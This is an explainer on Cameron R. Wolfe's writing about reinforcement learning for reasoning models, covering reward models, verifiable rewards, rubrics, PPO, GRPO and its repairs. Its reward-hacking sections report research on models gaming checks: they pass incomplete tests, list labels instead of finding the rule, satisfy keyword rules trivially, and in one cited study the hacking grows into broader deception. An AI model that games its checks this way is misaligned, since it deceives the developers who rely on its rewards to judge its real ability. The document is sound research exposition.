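# Cameron R. Wolfe on reasoning models, GRPO and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

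## Who Cameron R. Wolfe is and what the explainers cover

Cameron R. Wolfe is a research scientist at Netflix and the writer of Deep (Learning) Focus, a newsletter of long technical explainers about artificial intelligence. Since early 2025, many of these explainers have covered how developers use reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and reward, to make reasoning models. A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, often thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's o1-preview, released in 2024, was among the first. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 with a detailed technical report, which gave outsiders their first good look at how such a model is made.

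Wolfe's personal site, *Leveraging AI to solve practical problems at scale…*, lists a 2023 computer science doctorate from Rice University and jobs at Salesforce, Alegion and Rebuy Engine before Netflix. Wolfe promises in the biography under *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a November 2025 post, that the newsletter "will always be free and open to read", with paid subscriptions optional. Wolfe reports more than 51,000 subscribers.

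None of the listed employers is OpenAI or DeepSeek, so Wolfe writes as an outside reader of published papers. This matters most for closed models such as o1. Wolfe concedes in *Demystifying Reasoning Models* that outsiders know almost nothing about how o1 works, since OpenAI had disclosed little more than a sentence and a plot. Wolfe therefore relies on open models, above all DeepSeek-R1, to explain how reasoning models are trained.

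### The posts and how Wolfe builds them

Wolfe began the run in February 2025 and, going by the dates in Wolfe's archive, returned to the subject almost monthly from that autumn:

- 18 February 2025, *Demystifying Reasoning Models*: what separates o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 from ordinary language models.
- 29 September 2025, *REINFORCE: Easy Online RL for LLMs*: the basic mathematics of RL for language models, and a case for simple algorithms.
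- 27 October 2025, *PPO for LLMs: A Guide for Normal People*: Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm long standard for training on human preferences.
- 24 November 2025, *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*: the cheaper algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and most open reasoning models.
- 5 January 2026, *GRPO++: Tricks for Making RL Actually Work*: faults that appear in plain GRPO at large scale, and published repairs.
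- 16 February 2026, *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*: scoring by checklist, for tasks such as creative writing where no automatic test exists.
- After March 2026, *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*: how performance grows with the computing power spent on RL.
- After March 2026, Wolfe's standalone overview of RL for language models, from first principles to the training of agents.

The 2025 posts mostly explain how the methods work, while the 2026 posts deal much more with where the methods fail and how far they extend. Anyone who stops at the November 2025 post therefore gets a more optimistic view than Wolfe now presents.

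Wolfe also wrote about RL well before reasoning models existed, in a series that began in September 2023. The third part, *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, describes PPO as "incredibly easy to understand and use". Two years later, in the REINFORCE post, Wolfe called the same algorithm expensive and complex, with four copies of the language model to hold in memory at once. The assessments differ because the older post compared PPO with an even more awkward predecessor, while the newer one compared it with methods that need far fewer components.

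In a typical explainer, Wolfe states the problem a paper addresses, quotes the paper's motivation, and derives the central formula line by line. He then often writes the same computation as pseudocode in the style of PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks. Readers check the result, and one of them questioned a line of code in the GRPO post that subtracted a quantity from itself.

Wolfe relies on Nathan Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an online textbook that Wolfe calls the RLHF Book. Wolfe quotes it repeatedly across the posts and puts it first on the reading list in the 2026 overview. Agreement between Wolfe and Lambert is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

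Wolfe's stated aim is to open RL research to people outside the top laboratories. Wolfe argues that PPO required so much specialist knowledge and computing power that a handful of labs did much of the work, and that simpler algorithms and public explanations can help more people take part. Wolfe ends the 2026 overview by hoping that readers will test ideas of their own, and had already urged practitioners in the older PPO post not to avoid RL "simply due to a lack of understanding or familiarity". This aim gives Wolfe a reason to like GRPO, whose main attraction is that more people can afford to run it.

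### From raw text to a tuned model

Wolfe's account of reasoning models starts with the pipeline that came before them. Developers first *pretrain* a network only to predict the next token in vast amounts of internet text. The resulting base model continues a text fluently, but Wolfe notes that its output may be repetitive, uninteresting or unhelpful to the person asking.

The next stage is supervised finetuning (SFT). The model still trains on next-token prediction, but the text now consists of good example answers, which it learns to imitate. A full answer generated for a given prompt is called a *completion*.

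The last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's choices between answers supply the reward. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, popularised the recipe of finetuning a model on examples, training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then using RL to train the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Wolfe uses "RLHF" for only the last two steps, while Lambert also counts the finetuning as the first step, but this is only a difference in terminology.

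Wolfe credits SFT and RLHF with much of the difference between ChatGPT and its lesser-known predecessors. Wolfe estimates that everything after pretraining generally took less than 10 per cent of the total training cost. Reasoning models have quickly raised that share because they add another, much longer stage of RL, in which a rule or a test supplies the reward. Wolfe, like most of the field, calls this stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

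### Preference data and the reward model

Lambert calls it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function, so developers collect comparisons instead. Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two completions and a label for the better one, which comes from a human annotator or another language model. Wolfe points out that picking the better of two answers is fairly intuitive and spares annotators from writing answers from scratch, though they still need detailed guidelines.

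A *reward model* turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output layer, which produces a single number r for a prompt and a completion. To train it, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as the backbone of reward modelling. The assumption is that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

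`P(chosen beats rejected) = sigmoid(r(chosen) - r(rejected))`

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^-z), squeezes any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The loss, which is the quantity that training makes as small as it can, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

`loss = -log sigmoid(r(chosen) - r(rejected))`

Suppose an annotator prefers answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 1.0. The gap is 1, so the model's probability that A is preferred is the sigmoid of 1, about 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is -1, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. In both cases training raises A's score relative to B's, but the gradient with respect to the gap is nearly three times as large in the second case, where the model had the order wrong.

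Adding ten points to both scores would not change the loss, so a score of 2.0 is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

A single score can't fully capture people's preferences. Lambert notes in the lecture that preferences drift and depend on how a question is framed. They can also be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, and no three scores can reproduce that pattern. The score also combines several different qualities, such as helpfulness and honesty. Lambert therefore describes reward models as proxy objectives. A language model trained against one is optimized for an estimate of what people prefer, and that estimate can be wrong in ways that training will exploit.

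Some developers skip the reward model and use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on a fixed set of comparisons. Wolfe covered this method in a separate post in July 2025. Standard RLHF keeps the reward model because it can score completions that no annotator has seen.

### The loop that RLHF and RLVR share

In the vocabulary of RL, the language model under training is the *policy*: a rule that gives each possible next token a probability, given the prompt and the text so far. Wolfe describes the same cycle for both kinds of training:

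1. Take a batch of prompts and let the current policy generate one or more completions for each.
2. Give every completion a reward.
3. Change the policy's weights so that well-rewarded completions become more probable, then go back to the first step with the updated policy.

Wolfe calls this kind of training *online* because the policy keeps generating new completions to learn from. Direct Preference Optimization is offline because it trains on a fixed dataset.

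The weight change in the third step is the hard part. Ordinary neural network training follows the slope of a loss, and a unit test that a program passes or fails has no slope. The derivation in the REINFORCE post shows the way round this, and it is a fair sample of how Wolfe works. The goal is the expected reward, meaning the reward of each possible completion weighted by its probability. A standard identity replaces the slope of a probability with the probability times the slope of its logarithm. The probability of a whole completion is a product of token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum, and everything in that sum that does not depend on the policy's weights drops out. What remains is the basic *policy gradient*:

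`gradient = average over completions of [ reward × sum over tokens of the gradient of log π(token | text so far) ]`

Here π is the policy. The reward enters only as a multiplier, so it can come from anything that returns a number, such as a neural network, a string comparison or a person. The formula is also crude, because it pushes up the probability of every token in a completion with a reward of 1, including any mistaken steps, while a completion with a reward of 0 contributes nothing.

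Wolfe lists two practical problems with this basic version. The estimate is noisy from one batch to the next, and nothing prevents a single update from being large enough to damage the model. Most later algorithms start by replacing the raw reward with an *advantage*, which is how much better an action or completion scored than expected. PPO and GRPO differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. Many training runs also subtract a *KL penalty*, which grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model before RL began.

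RLHF and RLVR differ at the second step. RLHF uses the reward model's score as the reward, while RLVR uses a *verifiable reward*, the result of a rule or test that a program can apply. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer from the completion and compares it with a known correct answer. For a coding problem, it runs the generated code against a set of test cases.

For the prompt "What is 17 × 6?", a reward model might score a completion ending in 102 at 1.4 and one ending in 96 at 0.9, depending partly on how clear and confident each sounds. An answer check gives them 1 and 0. A naive string comparison would also give 0 to a completion ending in "one hundred and two", though that answer is right. Wolfe discusses such false negatives and reports that developers have cut them drastically by asking a language model whether two answers match. This puts a learned judge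 back into a process whose appeal was not needing one, although judging whether two numbers are equal is a much narrower job than judging quality.

Wolfe cautions that solutions in mathematics and programming are usually "verifiable" by computer only after someone, typically a human, has supplied the correct answers. Only a few properties, such as an output's format or length, can be checked with a hard-coded rule alone. RLVR therefore still needs human labour to write answer keys and tests, whereas RLHF needs it to compare outputs.

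Developers usually pair RLHF with PPO to make chat models helpful and harmless, and RLVR with GRPO to improve reasoning. Wolfe stresses that these pairings are conventions. Either algorithm can work with either kind of reward, so a result from combining GRPO with verifiable rewards does not by itself show which of the two was responsible.

Wolfe takes three positions on the topics these explainers share. First, automatically checked rewards are harder to game than the scores of a learned reward model, so they allow much longer training. Second, GRPO is a simpler version of PPO that uses less compute and works well, but it needs fixes before it can train reliably at large scale. Third, long, self-correcting reasoning emerges from reinforcement learning with the right rewards, without anyone programming it in.

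## Verifiable rewards compared with human preferences

RLHF suits general helpfulness and RLVR suits reasoning because their rewards measure different things. People can say which of two answers they prefer on almost any subject, but a rule can only score answers that someone knows how to check. Wolfe argues that a rule, where one exists, is a better reward than a learned model because it is harder to game.

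Wolfe notes that a reward model can overfit to incidental features of good answers, such as their length or formatting, so some completions score better than they deserve. A long training run will probably sample such completions, even if a short one never does, and each later update then makes them more likely because the algorithm optimizes only the score. This is called reward hacking, and it means the score rises while the answers stop improving or get worse. Checking whether an answer equals a known value, such as 102, leaves much less room for it. Developers can therefore train for longer, and reasoning models keep improving as they do.

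DeepSeek's training choices are good evidence for this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero on rule-based rewards alone for 10,400 steps. For its successor, DeepSeek-R1, the company used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. This 26-fold gap shows how little DeepSeek trusted its reward models over a long run, though it does not isolate the effect of the reward, because the two runs also differed in their tasks.

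In February 2025, Wolfe wrote that DeepSeek's rule-based system "avoids reward hacking", but by November claimed only that verifiable rewards reduce the risk. *Lecture 5* of Lambert's RLHF Book course presents mathematics and code as domains that avoid RLHF's reward hacking problems, but later studies support Wolfe's more cautious claim.

### How a program checks an answer

A program that checks mathematics answers needs to find them in a predictable place, so developers tell the model to put its final answer in a box or between tags. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a program that compared this answer with a reference and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This accuracy reward ignores the reasoning, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out earns as much as a sound derivation. DeepSeek left proofs out of its 26,000 mathematics questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are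 correct.

Math-Verify, a popular package that parses mathematical answers, avoids some of the false negatives of plain string matching. Wolfe quotes the developers of OpenThinker-32B, an open reasoning model, who got more usable examples and better models when a language model compared the answers instead. But they were choosing examples for a model to imitate. If the same judge supplied the reward in RL, training would reinforce every wrong answer it accepted.

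For code, the reward is only as reliable as the tests. Codeforces and AtCoder, two programming contest sites, keep their original tests private, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs that generate new ones for more than 7,600 problems. It discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then kept those that exposed faults in incorrect submissions. This filter is sensible but covers only mistakes that people had already made, and a policy may make different ones. Tests can also be slow to run, which DeepSeek gives as the reason for its limited use of RL on software engineering, where DeepSeek-R1 improved little on the company's earlier chat model, DeepSeek-V3.

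Questions that a model can guess cause a different problem. If the policy guesses at random in 16 completions for a multiple-choice question with four options, about four will earn the full reward, and training will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guesses. Wolfe warns that this damages training and says that developers commonly remove such questions. DeepSeek nonetheless included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions in its training data, with four to eight options each. DeepSeek's model is Wolfe's main example of successful RLVR, which suggests that guessable questions weaken the training signal without necessarily ruining it.

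### DeepSeek-R1's four training stages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Wolfe presents DeepSeek-R1 as the example of how to fix this by combining both kinds of reward. Its training had four stages:

1. Cold-start SFT. DeepSeek finetuned its base model on thousands of long chains of thought. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated the originals, the company kept those that were correct and readable, and human annotators and a language model rewrote them in a more conversational style.
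2. RL for reasoning. The rewards came from rules, plus a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. If 900 of 1,000 words are in the right language, this reward is 0.9. It slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable text.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. The model from the second stage generated several answers to each reasoning prompt, and DeepSeek kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Another 200,000 examples covered general tasks such as writing and translation, many of them reused from DeepSeek-V3's training data.
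4. RL with mixed rewards. Rules scored the reasoning problems, while two reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, and the harmlessness model scored the chain of thought as well.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports benchmark scores after each stage. IF-Eval tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions about its output, ArenaHard uses a GPT-4 model to judge answers to open-ended requests, and AIME is an American mathematics competition.

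| Model | IF-Eval | ArenaHard | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for comparison | 46.6 | 53.6 | 77.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 after stage 1 | 71.7 | 77.0 | 59.0 |
| After stage 2 | 72.0 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| After stage 3 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
| After stage 4 | 83.3 | 92.3 | 79.8 |

In the second stage, RL with rule-based rewards raised the AIME score by 15 points, barely raised IF-Eval and lowered ArenaHard. The fourth stage, which added preference rewards, raised ArenaHard by 17 points and AIME by fewer than two. Each kind of reward mostly improved what it measured, which supports Wolfe's view that they are complementary. The ArenaHard gain is weaker evidence because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's own prompt format to label the data for its helpfulness model.

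Wolfe's outline of the stages matches the paper, but some of his details do not. He describes the fourth stage as RLHF and says that both of its reward models learned from pairs of answers that people had ranked. But a language model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the better answer in the 66,000 helpfulness pairs. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference in score. The harmlessness model learned from answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labeled "safe" or "unsafe" on its own rather than compared with another.

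Wolfe also says that DeepSeek-V3 verified the general examples in the third stage, but in the paper it checked answers to reasoning problems against known solutions. Wolfe quotes an earlier version of the paper, and the revised text is much more detailed. *Nature* published the work later in 2025.

### The prediction about following instructions

In February 2025 Wolfe observed that DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models did worse than standard models on instruction-following tests such as IF-Eval. Wolfe predicted that this would reverse, because a reasoning model can use its chain of thought to work out what a prompt requires. Wolfe repeated the prediction that November.

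DeepSeek's results offer some support for that mechanism. In the third stage, the company added chains of thought to some of the general examples. It reports that these helped the model notice format constraints and understand what users wanted, and IF-Eval scores rose by six points in that stage. But the stage also included many other changes, and with DeepSeek-R1-Zero as the baseline, the largest IF-Eval gain came from the cold-start examples.

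By February 2026, Wolfe credited the best reasoning models with "strong instruction following capabilities" and recommended them as judges partly for that reason. The weakness seems to have faded, but Wolfe gives no benchmark comparison with standard models and so has not shown that reasoning models overtook them.

Benchmark scores alone would not settle this, since developers now train instruction following with verifiable rewards too. A rule might check that a product description uses the word "durable" three times, and a text that ends with "durable durable durable" would pass. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes how models can exploit flaws in such checks to earn more reward without doing the task any better. Earlier researchers had responded to this problem by bringing back a learned judge, either a preference reward model or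 a language model that checks whether the answer fulfils the request.

### Evidence that models game verifiers

Rewards for code can be hacked because test coverage is always incomplete. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a program may pass the available tests and fail on inputs they omit. It also describes a hack in tasks where a model must find the rule behind a set of labelled examples. Models trained with RLVR often skip the rule and list the label of each example, which the checker accepts because it checks only whether the labels are right.

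The checking program can also contain bugs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) warns that if a verifier accepts printed output as evidence of correctness, it can reward code that does not implement the function at all. The paper proposes fuzzing the verifier before training, which means testing it on many odd inputs to see what it wrongly accepts.

Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter, and *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) summarises both sides. Plesner and colleagues found that training with up to 20 per cent verifier noise gave performance within one point of training with a clean verifier. Zhang compared leaky tests with hardened ones and found signs that a trained model's wrong programs were ones its base model already produced. But Egashira and colleagues found that systematic errors could delay learning, halt it or make it collapse.

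Differences in the kind of error probably explain much of the disagreement. If a checker accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and its mistakes are random, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. Training still favours correct answers, but the signal is weaker. The difference between the two rates, here 0.7, is Youden's index. According to the same summary, Rad and colleagues found that as long as this index is positive, noise changes how long training takes but not where it ends up. A checker that makes few mistakes but always accepts one particular trick may have a higher index, but a policy that learns the trick earns a reward of 1 every time and can gain nothing more by solving the problem.

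Zhang's finding that models inherit their wrong programs is only partly reassuring, because a behavior that is rare in the base model can become common after RL. Khalifa and colleagues, also cited in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that RL amplifies hacking that began with a small amount of contamination in the earlier training data.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the damage from reward hacking more directly than most of this work. Researchers usually have to infer hacking from separate evaluations because they don't know the true reward for each completion. In this study, models had to explain the decisions of policy rules written as code, and a program could compute the true reward exactly. The researchers trained models of 4 billion parameters against seven degraded verifiers, each with a single fault. One verifier that erred towards acceptance reduced the true reward in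 every replication, significantly in most, and a second of this kind did more harm. The experiment covers one task and small models, but it suggests that developers should worry more about wrong answers that pass than about the rejected correct answers that Wolfe discusses at greater length.

Wolfe recommends monitoring performance on held-out problems to detect reward hacking. This catches a policy that has memorised its training set. But it won't catch a trick that works on any problem if the same faulty checker scores both sets, so the held-out problems need a stricter checker than the one used in training.

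Wolfe's claim therefore holds best for math problems with short, definite answers, where there is little to exploit. It is weaker for code, where the reward depends on how thorough the tests are.

### Why "harder to game" does not mean "safe"

Even a perfect checker measures only correctness, so a model that learns from it gets better at solving harmful problems as well as harmless ones. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that users can trick the model into producing dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes these plans more workable. DeepSeek rates the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to GPT-4o's. The company needed a separate harmlessness reward in the fourth stage because the rules for mathematics and code don't discourage harmful answers.

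Reward hacking may also affect behaviour outside the task. In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that learned to hack rewards in the company's real coding environments. According to *Wrong the Same Way*, the hacking generalised into broader misalignment, meaning harmful or deceptive behaviour well beyond the coding tasks. The training used tests of the kind Wolfe counts as verifiable rewards.

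In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by contrast, a model learned some hacks and sometimes found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more broadly misaligned. This experiment used RL alone, while the Anthropic team also trained its models on synthetic documents. That may explain the different results, though the set-ups differ in other ways too. Wolfe mostly treats reward hacking as a threat to the stability of training and the quality of answers. If the Anthropic result holds more widely, a faulty test could also make a model more broadly misaligned.

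### Rubrics for tasks that no program can check

Many valuable tasks, such as medical advice and creative writing, have no answer key. For these, Wolfe proposed in February 2026 that developers use rubrics: checklists, often written for one particular prompt, that a language model uses to judge a completion. Each criterion has a weight, and the simplest version of the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the completion meets:

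`reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria`

For example, the rubric for a medical question might have an essential criterion with weight 1.0, an important one with 0.7 and an optional one with 0.3. A completion that meets only the first two earns 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, this score is the ordinary RLVR reward. In a second version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so there are no weights to tune.

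Wolfe's leading example is an experiment from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which used GRPO to train the open model Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of about 20,000 prompts, one medical and one scientific. OpenAI models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt using a reference answer, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini judged the responses. For the baseline, the same judge scored each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The best rubric method improved on the baseline by up to 31 per cent in relative terms on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, and by 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

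The smaller gain is the more convincing one. GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also scored the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to please this judge would look better than it was. GPQA-Diamond has known correct answers. The main experiment also found only small gains over a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric. In a follow-up, the team trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

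| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 23.9% |
| Judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge either a reference answer or a rubric added about eight points, and giving it both added twelve. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the judge with a reference answer, but the difference in their table is 0.3 points. The best automatic rubrics still required someone to supply a good answer first, as RLVR does.

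Rubrics also leave a language model in charge of the scoring. Wolfe lists five biases in such judges:

- Position: favouring an answer because of where it appears in the prompt.
- Verbosity: giving longer answers higher scores.
- Self-enhancement: favouring the judge's own output.
- Capability: struggling to assess answers to problems that the judge cannot solve itself.
- Distribution: giving some scores too often, such as mostly 3s on a scale of 1 to 5.

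DeepSeek guarded against the first two biases by shuffling the order of answers and matching their lengths in its preference data. A policy can exploit any remaining biases during long RL training, which Wolfe calls one of the biggest risks of rubric rewards. He describes how Huang and colleagues dealt with this when training a model called Rubicon. After a first round of RL, they examined completions with suspiciously high scores, sorted the model's tricks into types and wrote a new rubric to penalise them. This let them train for many more steps, but it worked only because they could recognise the tricks.

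Rubrics can also improve training where an automatic check already exists. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise faulty steps in a solution, which a check of the final answer would miss.

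## How GRPO simplifies PPO, and what had to be repaired

A reinforcement learning algorithm turns rewards into changes in the policy's weights, whether the rewards come from an answer check, a rubric or a reward model. Wolfe's second position is that GRPO does this much more simply than PPO, but that its plain version has problems in large training runs.

### The policy gradient with a baseline

The basic policy gradient multiplies each completion's gradient by its reward. If a reward model gives two completions 0.9 and 1.1, this pushes both up by nearly the same amount, although the useful information is that one beat the other. Most algorithms therefore subtract a *baseline*, an estimate of the expected reward, and multiply by the resulting advantage instead:

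`advantage = reward - baseline`

With a baseline of 1.0, the multipliers become -0.1 and 0.1, so training makes the worse completion less likely. Wolfe notes that a baseline reduces the noise in the gradient without biasing it, as long as the baseline depends only on the prompt and the text so far.

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, uses the average reward over the batch or over all of training as its baseline, which mixes easy prompts with hard ones. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead samples several completions for each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. If four completions earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong one has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of -1/3.

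### What PPO adds

PPO gets its baseline from a critic and also limits how far each update can go. The limit matters because PPO usually makes two to four updates on the same batch, and after the first one the policy is no longer the model that wrote the completions. For every token, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, then maximizes:

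`min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 - ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )`

The clip function holds the ratio inside the given range, and ε is often 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the ratio passes 1.2, so the token no longer affects the gradient. For a negative advantage, the same happens below 0.8. Taking the minimum means that the limit applies only to changes in the favoured direction, so the gradient can still correct a token that an update has moved the wrong way.

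The critic is usually a copy of the language model with an extra output that predicts the expected final reward at each token. Suppose it predicts 0.6 halfway through a solution, and 0.1 one token later, after the model writes a wrong number. That token can get a penalty of -0.5, while the sound steps before it get almost none. Because the critic may be wrong, PPO can also use the actual final reward, and a setting called λ, between 0 and 1, controls the mix. At λ = 0, PPO uses only the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. At λ = 1, it uses the final reward minus the prediction, so the critic serves only as a baseline.

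### Wolfe's case against the critic

Wolfe gives two reasons for dropping the critic. First, researchers designed PPO for networks that learned games and robot control from scratch, where one noisy update could ruin the policy. A language model has already had extensive pretraining, so it is less easily destabilized. Second, developers usually score only the whole answer, and Wolfe doubts that a critic can learn accurate values for every token from that single score.

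Wolfe's main evidence is *Back to Basics* (2024), by Ahmadian and colleagues, which tested simpler algorithms in RLHF. PPO worked best with λ at 1, the noisiest setting, which suggests that noise was not the main problem. REINFORCE and RLOO both beat PPO. Wolfe reports that RLOO with four samples per prompt had a win rate 10.4 percentage points higher than PPO's on summarization, 14.5 points higher on dialogue, and 32.1 points higher with a Llama model.

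Hugging Face, which maintains widely used training software, found that RLOO needed 50 to 70 per cent less memory than PPO and ran two to three times faster. But RLOO's answers were only about as good as PPO's, so the large gaps in the earlier paper may partly reflect how well each team tuned PPO. Hugging Face tested only summarization, and Ahmadian and colleagues tested only summarization and dialogue, so neither result shows that a critic is useless for answers thousands of tokens long.

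### How GRPO computes an advantage

GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the critic with a comparison inside a group of completions to the same prompt:

`advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation`

With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 again, the mean is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct completion gets an advantage of (1 - 0.25) / 0.5 = 1.5 and each wrong one gets -0.5. Every token in a completion receives the same advantage, including those in any good steps of a wrong answer. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages would be 0.75 and -0.25, which are RLOO's values multiplied by a constant. GRPO's baseline is thus an old idea, and GRPO mainly adds this division and PPO's clipping to RLOO.

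If all four completions are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the compute used to generate it is wasted. The same is true when all four are wrong.

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so it affects the advantage calculation, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Wolfe observes that many developers now leave the penalty out when training reasoning models, because learning to write long chains of thought requires the policy to move far from its starting point.

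Wolfe's GRPO code is pseudocode and needs small fixes to run. It computes log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary without selecting those of the sampled tokens, and it uses the old policy's log-probabilities without defining them, though his text below the code explains how to. The lines that average each group's rewards also drop a dimension. This normally causes an error, but if the number of prompts equals the group size, the code runs and subtracts the wrong means.

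### What dropping the critic saves

Wolfe's rule of thumb is that each billion parameters takes about 16 GB of memory to train and 2 GB to run. Training needs more because the hardware must also hold gradients and the optimizer's running statistics. For a 32-billion-parameter policy, with every other model the same size, the rule gives these totals:

| Method | Models to train (512 GB each) | Models to run (64 GB each) | Total |
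|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | Policy, critic | Reference model, reward model | 1,152 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 640 GB |
| GRPO with a rule-based checker | Policy | Reference model | 576 GB |

GRPO removes the critic, which saves eight times as much as removing the reward model would. Wolfe uses this difference to correct the common misconception that GRPO removes the reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper by Shao and colleagues that introduced GRPO, used a reward model to score its completions.

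The totals are rough minimums that leave out the memory needed to process long texts. Wolfe estimates that just running a 32-billion-parameter model at its full context length of 131,000 tokens takes about 400 GB rather than 70 GB.

A drawback of GRPO that the table does not show is that it needs many completions per prompt for a stable average. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each of 16 prompts, whereas PPO can use the same 1,024 completions on 1,024 different prompts. Generating completions takes most of the compute in RL. When the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Olmo 3, it used 5 to 14 times as much compute on generation as on updating the policy.

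### DAPO's four repairs

After DeepSeek-R1 appeared, many teams tried plain GRPO and could not reproduce R1's results. In January 2026, Wolfe described the symptoms as noisy rewards, overlong wrong answers and a collapse in *entropy*, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy collapses, the completions in a group become nearly identical, leaving little to compare.

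Yu and colleagues addressed these faults in *DAPO* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and plain GRPO brought it to only 30 per cent on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reported 47 per cent for its own RL run on a model of this size. With four changes, the team reached 50 per cent in half as many steps:

- **A higher upper clipping limit.** With ε at 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 gains nothing from rising past 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can go all the way to 1. Plain clipping therefore holds back the rare tokens through which a policy tries something new. DAPO raised the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. The difference is small but compounds: ten successive rises to the limit multiply a probability by about 12 instead of 6.
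- **Dynamic sampling.** DAPO discards groups that teach nothing and samples further prompts until the batch is full. This costs more generation per step but needs fewer steps.
- **Token-level loss.** Plain GRPO averages over the tokens in each completion before averaging over completions, so a token in a long answer counts for less than one in a short answer. DAPO averages over all tokens at once.
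- **Gentler treatment of overlong answers.** Penalizing every answer that hits the length limit punishes sound reasoning that merely ran out of room. DAPO phases the penalty in over the last 4,000 tokens before the limit.

Each change improved the final score. The token-level loss added least, but it also made training steadier. All of this evidence comes from mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Wolfe acknowledges that researchers commonly use mathematics as an inexpensive testbed and assume that their findings will apply to other domains.

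### Dr. GRPO's two biases

Liu and colleagues, in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), traced some of the problems to the GRPO formula. Suppose a group contains two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, each with an advantage of -0.5. Plain GRPO divides by the length of the answer, so each token gets a weight of -0.005 in the short answer and -0.0005 in the long one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly than short ones, and wrong answers grow longer. Among correct answers, dividing by length favours short ones.

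Their version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by the same constant regardless of the answer's length. If that constant is 1,000, every token in both wrong answers gets -0.0005, so the long answer's total penalty is ten times the short one's. Liu and colleagues found that answers kept getting longer under plain GRPO after rewards had levelled off. Longer output during training is therefore not by itself a sign of better reasoning, although Wolfe lists rising length among the signs of a healthy run.

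The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If only one of 16 completions is correct, the standard deviation is 0.25 and the correct completion gets an advantage of 3.75. If eight are correct, the standard deviation is about 0.52 and each correct completion gets 0.97. Without the division, the two advantages would be 0.94 and 0.50. The division gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, and Dr. GRPO removes it.

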